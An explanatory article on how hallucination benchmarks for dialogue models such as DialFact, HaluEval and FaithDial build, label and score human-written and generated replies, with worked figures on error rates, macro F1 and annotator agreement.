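# Testing whether dialogue models state false facts: generated and human-written replies as test material

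## What is being tested, and where the test replies come from

A dialogue model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that writes replies in a conversation. These systems sometimes state things that are false or that the text they are working from does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. To study how common hallucinations are and whether software can catch them, researchers need test replies that someone has already marked as right or wrong. Some of these replies come from models and others from people, who also get facts wrong when they chat.

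*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark, or standard test set, for fact-checking dialogue, gives an example in which one speaker mentions family in Ireland and asks whether the other has ever been there. The example has four possible replies and one sentence of evidence, which states that Ireland is an island in the North Atlantic. The first reply, "I haven't been but want to!", contains nothing to look up. The second says that Ireland is an island in the north Atlantic and is labelled SUPPORTED because it matches the evidence. The third puts Ireland in the north Pacific and is labelled REFUTED. In the fourth, the speaker has heard that Ireland is the most popular tourist location in Europe. That claim can be checked, but not with this evidence, so the reply is labelled NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION (NEI).

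The NEI label describes a reply's relation to a particular piece of evidence, and better evidence could change it. An NEI reply is therefore not necessarily false. Gupta and colleagues also give this label to replies with no checkable fact, so it covers both the claim about tourism and the wish to visit. A single wrong detail makes a reply REFUTED. For example, a reply gets that label if it names two of Niagara's three waterfalls correctly and invents the third.

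### True, but not in the source

In many of these studies, the speaker sees a short source text, called the knowledge snippet, before replying. A reply is faithful if the snippet fully supports it, and factual if it is true, whatever the snippet contains. The two properties often go together, but a reply can have one without the other.

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange about *The Social Network*, a 2010 film about the founding of Facebook. The speaker, whose snippet summarises the start of the plot, remarks that the film "even has Justin Timberlake in it". This is true, but the snippet doesn't mention him. Dziri and colleagues classify the reply as hallucinated because their rule covers anything that cannot be verified from the snippet, "even if it is true in the real world". Under the *DialFact* rules, the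 same remark should be labelled SUPPORTED, because those labellers could search Wikipedia for more evidence, and Wikipedia lists Timberlake in the cast.

The stricter rule also applies to opinions and feelings. Saying one wants to visit Ireland would presumably count as a hallucination, since nothing in a sentence about the Atlantic supports the wish. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the labellers followed.

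*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how "hallucination", a word for text not grounded in its input, came to cover text that is wrong about the world. Some researchers, including Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *HalluLens*, resist this change. They reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data, and treat truth as a separate matter. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, though its answer is out of date. But if a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and a user asks where the document says they took place, "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the Games were held there. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) use both standards in their benchmark *HALOGEN*, checking output against the provided text for tasks such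 as summarising and against world knowledge for open questions.

### The model that writes and the verifier that checks

A benchmark can measure how often a dialogue model makes an error, or how often a verifier, the automatic system that judges replies, detects one. The same model can be tested both ways.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, ran both tests on ChatGPT. To measure the error rate, they had it answer each of a large set of user queries three times and kept the 5,000 queries on which its answers differed most, since differing answers are more likely to contain hallucinations. Human labellers then found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 responses, or 19.5%. Because the queries were chosen as likely to produce hallucinations, the rate on ordinary queries may well be lower.

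For the checking test, Li and colleagues made a false counterpart to each correct answer. They then showed ChatGPT one answer from each pair at random and asked whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT was right 62.59% of the time on question answering and 72.40% on dialogue, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A verifier's score measures how well it checks replies, not how often the model that wrote them is wrong. The researchers arranged for half the replies in the checking test to be false. A verifier could score 72% on a chatbot's replies whether the chatbot errs in one reply in a hundred or one in two.

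The two quantities are linked when software does the labelling. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) put 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding to current models, and a second model asked the follow-ups. For most of the domains, an automatic judge split the answers into single claims and looked up the sources they cited. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the judge could extract and verify. It was about 30% for the strongest configuration they tried, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search.

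Fan and colleagues then tested the judge against two graduate students on just over 120 claims from ten responses about research papers. The judge agreed with the students' consensus 97.0% of the time on whether the cited reference was correct, and 87.9% of the time on whether the reference supported the claim. Some of the judge's errors will have affected the 30% figure, but the agreement rates alone don't show whether they raised or lowered it.

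### Conversations between a wizard and an apprentice

Much of the human-written material comes originally from the *Wizard of Wikipedia* collection (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), which paired paid online workers to chat about everyday topics such as commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner. The other, the wizard, could see Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not.

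Before each of the wizard's turns, a search system showed the opening paragraphs of articles related to the last two messages, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the original topic. The wizard selected the sentence most relevant to the planned reply, or "no sentence used", and then typed the reply. This produced 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics. Dinan and colleagues collected them mainly to train a model that could take the wizard's place.

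Wizards were told to avoid parroting the sentence and to present what they knew in a fun and engaging way, but not to say only what the sentence supported. This matters when researchers use these dialogues to study hallucination, because many of the wizards' replies are bound to fail a strict faithfulness rule, partly because of the task they were given.

### Six sources of test replies

Models supply test replies in several ways. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, took 400 dialogues from a public archive of real chats and labelled them by hand. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, collected 91,785 "spontaneous" replies by having five models respond to existing dialogues under ordinary instructions. They also told GPT-4 to write deliberately false replies, which they called "induced". *HaluEval* uses a prompt for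 false replies that requests an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect", and then has ChatGPT pick the more convincing of two attempts. A program can make false replies without such a prompt by inserting "not" into a true sentence or swapping one name for another.

People can also produce falsehoods on request. For part of *DialFact*, workers received a conversation, some evidence and a label, and wrote a reply to fit them. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) tried something closer to an honest mistake by having a non-expert answer questions from memory and write down whatever came to mind.

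The kind of errors in a test set depends on how its replies were obtained. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many hallucination test sets, separates natural errors from those that researchers provoke (for instance, by withholding a document the model needs) and those they construct. It warns that a detector's performance on constructed errors may not carry over to natural ones. Natural errors also become less representative as models change. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) includes many outputs from older models and notes that their errors differ significantly from those of modern models.

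| Source of the reply | What it represents | What it may distort |
|---|---|---|
| Model, natural output | Errors a model makes when nobody asks for them | Rates vary by model and are hard to control; collected queries can be simpler than real users' (Ren and colleagues); old errors go out of date (*SHAM-Bench*) |
| Model, steered or prompted to be false | Disinformation that someone asks a model to write (Luo and colleagues) | The wording can carry traces of the instruction (Marín) |
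| Program, true sentence altered by rule | One known change to a fact | The mix of errors follows the editing procedure (*Mycelium*) |
| Person, ordinary conversation | The way people mix facts with opinion and experience | A strict faithfulness rule counts the opinions as hallucinations (Dziri and colleagues) |
| Person, written to order | Human wording, with the intended label known in advance | The writer of a false reply knows it is false, and follows house rules on wording |
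| Person, answer from failing memory | Mistakes by someone who does not know the answer | One person's habits can colour the whole set, as with Marín's single English-speaking writer |

The rows differ in authorship and in whether anyone meant the reply to be false. If a study compares a model's natural output with replies that people were asked to make false, both factors change at once, and either could explain a difference in the results.

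### Accuracy, macro F1 and agreement

Suppose a test set holds 100 replies, 80 SUPPORTED and 20 REFUTED, and a verifier labels every one SUPPORTED. Its accuracy, the share of replies it labels correctly, is 80%, even though it misses all 20 false replies.

Macro F1 reveals this weakness because it is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. For each label, precision is the share of the verifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of replies deserving the label that receive it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For SUPPORTED, the lazy verifier has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. For REFUTED, it has no correct answers, so its F1 is 0. Its macro F1 is therefore 0.44.

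Real verifiers can show the same gap. When Luo and colleagues used Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to detect hallucinations, its accuracy was 63.54%, but its macro F1 was only 47.92% and its F1 on the hallucinated replies was 19.41%.

All of this assumes that the labels are right. To check them, researchers have several people label the same replies independently and measure how far they agree beyond chance. Say two people label the 100 replies, each calling 80 SUPPORTED and 20 REFUTED, and they agree on 90. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa, the usual measure, is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha,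 another common measure, is interpreted in much the same way.

Ren and colleagues report moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.591) among three people judging whether a chatbot's answer contained a hallucination. When trained labellers disagree that often, some of a verifier's apparent mistakes will be cases that people also disagree on.

### Why use both kinds of reply

Researchers use human-written replies for three reasons, even though their concern is with models and model replies are easy to generate.

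People and models may make different errors. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, Marín's non-expert might describe the repair of misfolded proteins, which is a whole mechanism from a neighbouring subject. In *HaluEval*, one of the errors ChatGPT was asked to produce only replaces "Conservative" with "Labour Party". A verifier could be good at detecting one kind of error and poor at detecting the other.

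Human-written and generated replies may also differ in style, even when they contain the same error. Gupta and colleagues included human-written replies to cover the vocabulary and style of conversations between people. A verifier trained only on tidy machine-generated text may make mistakes on slang or unfinished sentences.

The last reason is that a verifier may have learned to recognize the style of false replies instead of the errors in them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do, because wrong answers tended to be longer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got near-perfect detection scores on widely used test sets with a simple measure of text similarity, and they attribute this to the way those sets were built.

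Human-written replies lack the cues that come from machine writing, but they can contain others. In TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with human-written answers, Marín found that the true answers were longer and more hedged than the false ones. A verifier that had learned to distrust short answers would therefore look better on this set than it was, while one that distrusted long answers would do badly.

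## Human conversations and the models trained on them, labelled by the same rules

Dialogue models of the early 2020s learned from recorded conversations between people, including the wizard-and-apprentice chats. If the people in those recordings strayed from their sources, a model that hallucinates might only be imitating them. In 2022, Dziri and colleagues investigated this by having the same two linguists apply one set of labels to human replies and to replies from models trained on the human conversations.

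Dziri and colleagues audited three collections. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the knowledge snippet averages 27 words. In CMU-DoG, pairs of people discuss a film using about 215 words of its Wikipedia article, and sometimes one of them is assigned to persuade the other to watch it. TopicalChat covers many subjects and supplies about 300 words from Wikipedia, Reddit and the news. The audit excluded Wizard of Wikipedia turns in which the wizard had not selected a passage, so the human rates for that collection cover only replies whose writers had just chosen a source.

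The linguists, two students trained for the task, labelled 200 human replies from each collection. They agreed closely on whether the source supported a reply, with a kappa between 0.83 and 0.89. Four crowd workers, who had passed a test and a trial round, then labelled 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies. In a separate check, three workers judged the same replies, with a kappa of 0.75.

### The labels

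Each reply gets one of five labels for its relation to the snippet.

| Label | When it applies | Example from Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The snippet supports everything in the reply | With a snippet defining dragons, the wizard calls them legendary creatures found in the myths of many cultures |
| Hallucination | The snippet supports none of it | With a snippet about time-travel plots, the wizard names a favourite *Harry Potter* story |
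| Partial hallucination | The snippet supports some of it | The wizard agrees that romance looks unattainable as people portray it, then paraphrases the snippet's definition of love |
| Generic | The reply conveys no facts | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | The snippet supports the reply, but the reply ignores or misleads the partner | The partner can't find a job and asks what the wizard does; the wizard explains what marketing is for |

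A second set of labels describes the kind of remark. The two most common kinds in this material are disclosure, which reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences, and edification, which offers information that is in principle objective. The other four are advice, agreement, questions and bare acknowledgements such as "Yeah". One reply can contain several kinds, as the *Harry Potter* reply does with disclosure and edification.

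### What people and models did with the snippet

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned three models by training existing models further on the human conversations. GPT2, a general language model from 2019, reads the snippet and the conversation as one run of text. DoHA processes the two separately to make better use of the snippet. CTRL is GPT2 with control tokens, markers attached to the training replies to show how objective and well supported each one is. At test time, the researchers used the markers for objective, well-supported text.

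The linguists labelled 200 replies from each model on each collection. These are the results for Wizard of Wikipedia, in per cent; the remaining replies were generic.

| Author | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Hallucinated, total | Faithful and cooperative | Faithful but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
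| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |

People and GPT2 both have high totals for hallucinated replies, but people used the snippet much more often. Two-thirds of the people's hallucinated replies combined something from the snippet with material of their own. Counting the fully supported replies as well, about 75% of human replies used the snippet in some way, compared with about 31% of GPT2's.

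In one example, all three models reply to a partner who asks what the wizard thinks about cinematography. The snippet defines it as the art of motion-picture photography and mentions image sensors and film stock. GPT2's reply includes the line "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now", which the snippet doesn't support. DoHA's reply combines a claim to enjoy the art with a phrase from the definition, so the linguists called it a partial hallucination. CTRL's reply opens with "You're right", although nobody had made a claim, and then repeats the definition almost word for word.

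CTRL's low hallucination rate comes largely from copying of this kind. In 42% of its replies, the content was supported but did not fit the conversation, and most of those replies repeated large pieces of the snippet or all of it. Only 19.5% of its replies were both faithful and cooperative, compared with 24.1% for the human wizards. A benchmark that counted only hallucinations would still rank CTRL far ahead of the wizards.

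People hallucinated at similar rates in the other two collections, 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat, but far fewer of their replies were only partly hallucinated. In CMU-DoG, 61.4% of human replies were fully hallucinated and 5.1% partly so. In TopicalChat, the figures were 46.8% and 17.1%. Partly hallucinated replies are therefore more typical of Wizard of Wikipedia than of people in general, probably because its wizards had to select one relevant sentence before they typed.

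The crowd workers labelled 74.4% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia as hallucinated, against the linguists' 62.0%. Dziri and colleagues take this as larger-scale confirmation of the linguists' result, and both groups did find that most replies were hallucinated. But a 12-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of replies, so the two groups probably applied the rules differently. The comparison between people and models is more reliable because the linguists labelled both.

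### Whether the models amplify hallucination

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models trained on these conversations "amplify" the hallucinations in them. With 200 replies, the standard error is about 3 points for a single rate and 4 to 5 points for the difference between two rates. GPT2's total on Wizard of Wikipedia is 19.2 points above the human total, more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. DoHA's total is 6.5 points above the human total, a difference chance could easily produce.

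Full hallucination rose by 46.3 points, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partial hallucination fell. The 19.2 points that the paper describes as a rise in full hallucination are the rise in the total.

On the other two collections, GPT2 is again about 15 points above people. DoHA is clearly higher than people on TopicalChat, by 14.1 points, but its 6.0-point gap on CMU-DoG is not clear evidence of a difference. CTRL is within 1.3 points of people on both collections, which is no evidence of a difference.

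Another problem with the design is that the human replies came from the training portion of each collection and the model replies from the test portion, so people and models were continuing different conversations. Some conversations may lead to more opinions than others. Random sampling should even out much of this difference if the two portions are alike, but Wizard of Wikipedia's test portion includes topics that the training portion lacks, and a model may do worse on those.

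Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) had already compared people and models in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, using only test conversations on topics that also appear in training. They sampled 200 replies per system, each following a message with a question mark. Five annotators judged each reply, first on whether they could understand it and then on whether the source supported everything in it.

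By majority vote, the source fully supported only 15.6% of the human replies, a lower share than for any of the four models. The original model that Dinan and colleagues built for Wizard of Wikipedia reached 19.8%, which is not meaningfully different from the human figure. T5, a general language model from Google fine-tuned on the same conversations, reached 39.8%, and a multitask dialogue model called Dodeca reached 60.1%. A version of T5 with control tokens like those in CTRL reached 92.4%.

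This is close to the opposite of amplification. The questions may explain part of it, since many of them ask about the wizard's own life. One wizard, asked whether they had ever been to Kentucky, replied that their parents were from there and that they had visited a few times. Rashkin and colleagues count such a reply as unsupported even though it answers the question well. They did not test GPT2, so their results don't contradict the finding about that model. The results show that a model trained on these conversations can be at least as faithful as the people in them.

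Dziri and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several reasons why a model might add hallucinations of its own. One is that a model always continues from a human's words in training but from its own words in use, so an early error can lead to others. Another is that they had the models draw each word at random from the most likely candidates instead of always taking the top one.

### What the 62% counts

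The 62% is not a rate of false statements. Disclosure made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Much of the rest consisted of facts from outside the snippet, which Dziri and colleagues describe as "either true or false". The labels don't record which, so the audit contains no estimate of how often people said something untrue.

Some of what the workers said may well have been false. Dziri and colleagues note that workers sometimes took on a fictional persona. One wizard was given a snippet about good surfing waves being found mainly in the ocean, and changed "the ocean" to "the Pacific Ocean".

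A person who says they have been taking photographs for 15 years may be telling the truth, but the same sentence from GPT2 is false and misleading, because GPT2 has never taken a photograph. The linguists would mark both as unsupported disclosure, so the labels don't record this difference. A model trained on human small talk learns to produce many false claims like this.

### Rewriting the human replies

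Later in 2022, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues tried to remove the hallucinations from the training conversations. For *FaithDial*, they had ten trained crowd workers edit 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations as if the wizard were a bot that knew only the snippet.

The workers replaced anything the snippet didn't support with content it did support. They had to paraphrase the snippet rather than copy from it. They added facts to generic replies and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation. When the snippet couldn't answer the partner's question, the wizard had to admit this and move on to something the snippet did cover. If the partner's next message no longer made sense after an edit, the workers changed that too.

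In one conversation, the partner, who would love to surf but fears sharks, asks whether the wizard surfs. In the original reply, the wizard claims to love it. In the edited reply, the wizard says it is "just your virtual bot" and can't surf, sympathises about the sharks, and then paraphrases the snippet's explanation of how surfers ride a wave.

The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the partner's. Three new workers then checked 500 of the edited replies and judged 94.4% of them faithful. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues reported that 20.9% of replies in the original conversations were faithful and 71.4% were hallucinated.

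The researchers then trained the same T5 model on the original conversations and on the edited ones, a comparison the first audit had not made. The edited training set was only a third the size of the original. Human judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from the model trained on the original conversations and in 23.2% of replies from the one trained on the edited ones. Each figure is based on 200 replies, and the difference is about seven times its standard error. The judges also rated the second model's faithful replies as more cooperative and more engaging.

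The improvement carried over to conversations that nobody had edited. On TopicalChat, a T5 model trained on TopicalChat itself hallucinated in 71.4% of replies, compared with 41.0% for the FaithDial model. On CMU-DoG, the rates were 68.4% and 48.4%.

The training data makes a large difference but doesn't account for everything. About 5.6% of replies in the edited conversations are hallucinated, but T5 trained on them hallucinated four times as often. T5 trained and tested on the original conversations hallucinated in 48.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% of the human ones. "Amplification" doesn't describe these results well, because T5 hallucinated more often than the replies it was trained on in the first case and less often in the second.

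Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues also scored the models with an automatic critic, a classifier trained on the labelled and edited replies. T5's hallucination rate, as measured by the critic, fell from 46.5% to 4.3% with the change in training data. The human judges' figure was within 10 points of the critic's before the change but more than five times the critic's after it, so relying on the critic alone would have made the problem seem nearly solved.

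### Faithful replies that ignore the conversation

Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) argued in *CHARP* that models trained on FaithDial learned to paraphrase the snippet and pay little attention to their partner. They fine-tuned Microsoft's *GODEL* (2022), a dialogue model, on FaithDial, then tested it with only the snippet and none of the conversation. The wording of its replies overlapped somewhat less with the reference replies, with the score falling from 15.5 to 13.1, but its hallucination rate, as measured by the critic, improved from 0.3% to zero.

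Ghaddar and colleagues then built a test that a model can pass only by using the conversation. They rewrote 1,080 FaithDial examples so that each snippet contained one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In one example, the partner mentions early on that their sister is a baker in France. Several turns later, they ask whether she could work in a different country with good opportunities for bakers. The snippet lists 34,000 bakeries in France and about 10,000 in Germany. A good reply suggests Germany. FLAN-base, a small T5-type model trained on FaithDial, repeated the figures for both countries.

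Every example has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the last message contains everything the model needs, so here the partner asks about countries other than France. In the hard version, the model has to find the country in an earlier message. Human annotators judged how often each model properly addressed the partner's message.

| Model | Preparation | Correct, easy version | Correct, hard version |
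|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-base | Fine-tuned on FaithDial | 23% | 10% |
| GODEL-base | Fine-tuned on FaithDial | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned on FaithDial | 36% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B | Three examples in the prompt | 26% | 13% |
| Mixtral | Three examples in the prompt | 71% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | Three examples in the prompt | 66% | 56% |

The models trained on FaithDial did badly, but their low scores on the easy version make the cause harder to identify. Ghaddar and colleagues included that version as a control, reasoning that failure on it would suggest a mismatch between their test and a model's training data. FLAN-base failed on 77% of the easy examples, which may be partly because the FaithDial rules gave it little practice at discarding half a snippet. In both versions it usually repeated the whole snippet, which suggests that it was neglecting the latest message as well as the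 earlier ones.

The two Llama rows give the fairest comparison because the underlying model is the same. Fine-tuning on FaithDial doubled Llama's correct answers on the hard version, which counts against the claim that the training does harm. But it also replaced one kind of error with another. The prompted model answered the question and then added outside information in 37% of its replies on the hard version, while the fine-tuned model never did this. Instead, 54% of the fine-tuned model's replies repeated either the whole snippet or only the irrelevant part, compared with 9% for the prompted model. The much better results for ChatGPT and Mixtral don't isolate the effect of training, because those models are also larger.

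The objection to FaithDial's scoring is stronger. On the hard version, the critic flagged only 0.6% of GODEL's replies as hallucinated, although annotators found just 13% of GODEL's replies correct. It flagged 16.0% of the correct replies that human annotators had written. The critic compares a reply with the snippet alone, so it can flag a correct reply for including something that isn't in the snippet, such as a suggestion that somebody's sister could try moving to Germany.

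The critic's label is defensible under a strict faithfulness rule, because the advice is not in the source. A fairer rule would also allow a reply to draw on the conversation. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) applies such a rule to FaithDial, with Claude as the judge. Claude is instructed to accept facts from the snippet or earlier messages, as well as conversational filler that makes no factual claim, so the resulting rates are not comparable with the original critic's.

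### What became of these models

Meta and Microsoft no longer maintain their code for training small models for this kind of conversation. ParlAI, Meta's toolkit for training dialogue models, which included its BlenderBot chatbots, has been a read-only archive since November 2023. Microsoft stopped supporting the code for pretraining GODEL in May of that year, though the finished models remain available. General-purpose assistants can take a source text in the prompt and need no training on crowd workers' chats. GPT2's 81.2% is a result for a 2019 model trained to imitate those chats, and does not measure how often a current assistant hallucinates.

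Researchers still fine-tune models for the task, though usually larger ones. *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) adapts an 8-billion-parameter model to Wizard of Wikipedia by training less than 2% as many parameters. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning is still worthwhile. According to *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025), Alghisi and colleagues compared methods of adapting models to several types of dialogue in 2024 and found that fine-tuning helped more than putting examples in the prompt. This finding fits the Llama result better than the case against FaithDial.

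Recent work still uses small models too. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six models of 250 million to 7 billion parameters to answer in English and Hindi and to cite a numbered passage for each claim. The measured hallucination rate of the three T5-type models fell to 0.0% after they were trained on English dialogues with citations. That figure comes from an automatic check, and Pandya says that human evaluation is still needed. Human judges may find more hallucinations, since they put T5's rate after FaithDial training at 23.2%, while the critic's figure was 4.3%.

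## How one benchmark built a human half and a machine half

The audits of Wizard of Wikipedia did not establish which unsupported remarks were false. A test of verifiers needs that information and more false replies than a friendly chat usually contains. Gupta and colleagues had replies created specifically for DialFact. Programs and language models produced about half of the 22,245 replies, and paid workers wrote the rest. There are 10,436 replies for validation, such as tuning a verifier's settings, and 11,809 for the final test.

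Gupta and colleagues labeled every reply in their released files as "generated" or "written", so researchers can score a verifier on each half separately. All the replies continue Wizard of Wikipedia conversations at points where the wizard had selected a source sentence. New workers, not the original wizards, wrote the human replies.

### The three tasks

DialFact divides fact-checking into three tasks. A system first decides whether a reply contains a claim that can be checked. It then looks for Wikipedia sentences relevant to the claim, and finally labels the reply SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NEI (not enough information).

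Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the first task, because a program that called every reply checkable would be right for the roughly 88% of test replies that contain a checkable fact. The best method Gupta and colleagues tried was right 82.8% of the time, and its F1 on the uncheckable replies was only 39.1%.

The second task is hard because people in conversation leave things out. Park and Zubiaga (2026) found in *BiCon-Gate* that 44.3% of the test replies contain at least one pronoun, and pronouns make poor search terms. When Gupta and colleagues searched Wikipedia using only the reply, they retrieved 60.8% of the documents they needed. Adding the last two messages of the conversation raised this to 75.0%. Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, reached 81.9% by collecting ten documents for the reply and one for each earlier message. In one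 of their examples, a reply mentions "Paul", and only the earlier messages show that he is Paul McCartney and not Pope Paul I.

A verifier does poorly on the third task when the search for evidence fails. Park and Zubiaga's verifier labelled 62.7% of replies correctly when they gave it oracle evidence, the sentences that human annotators had chosen. With only the top passage from an automatic search, it labelled 34.9% correctly, about the same as guessing.

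### How programs made the generated half

Gupta and colleagues used four methods to generate replies.

The simplest method is negation. A program matches common sentence patterns and applies one of 42 rules to reverse the meaning, so that the reply about Ireland becomes "It is not an island in the north Atlantic right?" Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, had written such rules to cause errors in systems trained on FEVER, a large collection of short claims that people composed from Wikipedia. Some rules only insert "not", while others rebuild the sentence, for example by turning a statement about a film's director into "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y". One rule changes "X was born in Y" to "X was never born", which is certainly false but an unlikely mistake in conversation.

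The second method, substitution, replaces a name, number or organisation in the wizard's reply with another of the same type, taken from the conversation or from the articles the wizard saw. In a variant, the replacement comes from a tool that finds terms with similar meanings. The program can also replace an adjective with its opposite, such as "best" with "worst", but it leaves emotion words unchanged, presumably because changing "happy" to "sad" seldom makes a checkable claim false.

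The third method, mask-and-fill, uses two models. One picks out the words a verifier needs to reach a verdict, and the other, T5, fills the gaps left when those words are removed. Gupta and colleagues had trained T5 to restore missing words in wizards' replies with the correct source sentence in view. To get false replies, they instead gave it no evidence, a random sentence from the articles the wizard had seen, or a sentence about a similar person or thing. T5 then filled the gaps with details that suited the wrong source or had no source.

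For the last method, Gupta and colleagues trained the chatbot Blenderbot on Wizard of Wikipedia and had it write whole replies from the same three kinds of unsuitable evidence. They also set the temperature to 1.5, which they said was to get "unexpected and non-contextual entities" into the replies. A language model chooses each word from a list of probabilities, and a temperature above 1 makes unlikely words more likely. For example, if one word has a 90% chance and another has 10%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the second to about 19%.

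Blenderbot's developers ran it differently. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) favoured searching for high-probability replies, with a minimum length to keep them from being dull. A false Blenderbot reply in DialFact is therefore an induced error, even though nobody told the model to say something false.

The generated replies vary a lot in quality. In a conversation about cod, one correctly calls it a popular food with a mild flavour and dense, flaky flesh. Another, for the same conversation, describes "a large fruit with a bunch flower and a fleshy petals". The released files don't record which of the four methods produced a reply, so researchers can't easily separate the crude alterations from the more fluent inventions.

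### Keeping the replies that verifiers found confusing

These methods produced more replies than needed, so Gupta and colleagues kept up to four per conversation. To remove clumsy text, they first used GPT2 to measure how surprising each reply's wording was and dropped any that scored more than 1.1 times the average for its conversation.

Gupta and colleagues then ran four existing verifiers on the remaining replies and calculated the entropy of each verifier's answer, which measures how evenly the verifier spreads its probability over the possible labels. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the labels, where *p* is a label's probability. Using natural logarithms, a verifier that gives each of three labels a one-third chance has an entropy of 1.10, while one that gives 98% to a single label and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.11. They added up the four entropies for each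 reply, ranked the replies by the total, removed near-duplicates, and took the four with the highest totals.

The generated half therefore consists of replies that these verifiers were most uncertain about, which are not necessarily the ones they got wrong. If all four were confident but wrong about a reply, its entropy would be low and the filter would probably discard it.

The same kinds of verifier used to filter the generated replies later served as baselines in the DialFact experiments, so part of their difficulty with those replies comes from how the replies were selected. The human-written replies were not filtered this way.

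Selecting for difficulty can also select for bad labels. *TRUE* (2022) compares automatic consistency checks on 11 datasets, including DialFact, and reports a manual review of 80 examples that the three best checks all got wrong. The human label was wrong in 35 of them, compared with 10 of 100 examples chosen at random. The reviewers drew the 80 examples from all the datasets and selected them for wrong answers rather than high entropy, so the rate of label errors in DialFact's generated half could be quite different.

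After the filter, three workers labelled each generated reply, and the majority decided the label. They saw the conversation and candidate evidence from Wikipedia, and could search for more. The first worker could also edit a reply to make it fit the conversation, or mark it as incoherent. Gupta and colleagues dropped the incoherent replies, about 5%. Some "generated" replies therefore contain a person's edits, and the files don't mark which ones.

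### How workers wrote the other half

The workers who wrote replies to fit a given label had to include a checkable fact and use at least nine words. They were also to avoid spelling mistakes and phrases the instructions call "know-it-all", such as "did you know". For REFUTED replies, they were to avoid negation words such as "do not" and "no" as well. Without that rule, many workers would probably have taken a true sentence and added "not", as the program does.

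In one published example, the conversation ends with a question about when Elvis Presley died. The evidence gives the date as August 16, 1977 and calls him a leading figure in rock and roll. The SUPPORTED reply gives the correct date and says he helped pioneer "the popular sound of rock and roll". The REFUTED reply has the same two sentences with the date changed to August 25, 1988 and the music changed to rap. In the NEI reply, the speaker is still trying to remember the date, but adds that most people in Russia see Elvis as an idol.

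The substitution program could have produced the false reply about Elvis, which swaps one date for another and one kind of music for another. Swapping details is an easy way for a person to follow an instruction to make a true sentence false, but someone who misremembered Elvis's career would make a different kind of mistake. The task may also have influenced the NEI reply, since the instructions illustrate NEI with the claim that jazz is played everywhere in the world except Russia.

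A second worker then labelled each written reply. If that label differed from the one the writer intended, a third worker labelled the reply. Gupta and colleagues dropped the roughly 7% of written replies where the third label didn't match the intended one either.

Across both halves, 87 workers took part, after passing a test with 12 examples. They earned an average of $8 to $10 an hour.

### The labels in each half

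The test set contains these replies. "Personal" means that a reply has no checkable fact, and the percentages are shares of each half.

| Label | Generated | Written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | 2,446 (39%) | 1,493 (27%) | 3,939 |
| REFUTED | 1,195 (19%) | 2,740 (49%) | 3,935 |
| NEI, factual | 1,278 (21%) | 1,268 (23%) | 2,546 |
| NEI, personal | 1,305 (21%) | 84 (2%) | 1,389 |
| All | 6,224 | 5,585 | 11,809 |

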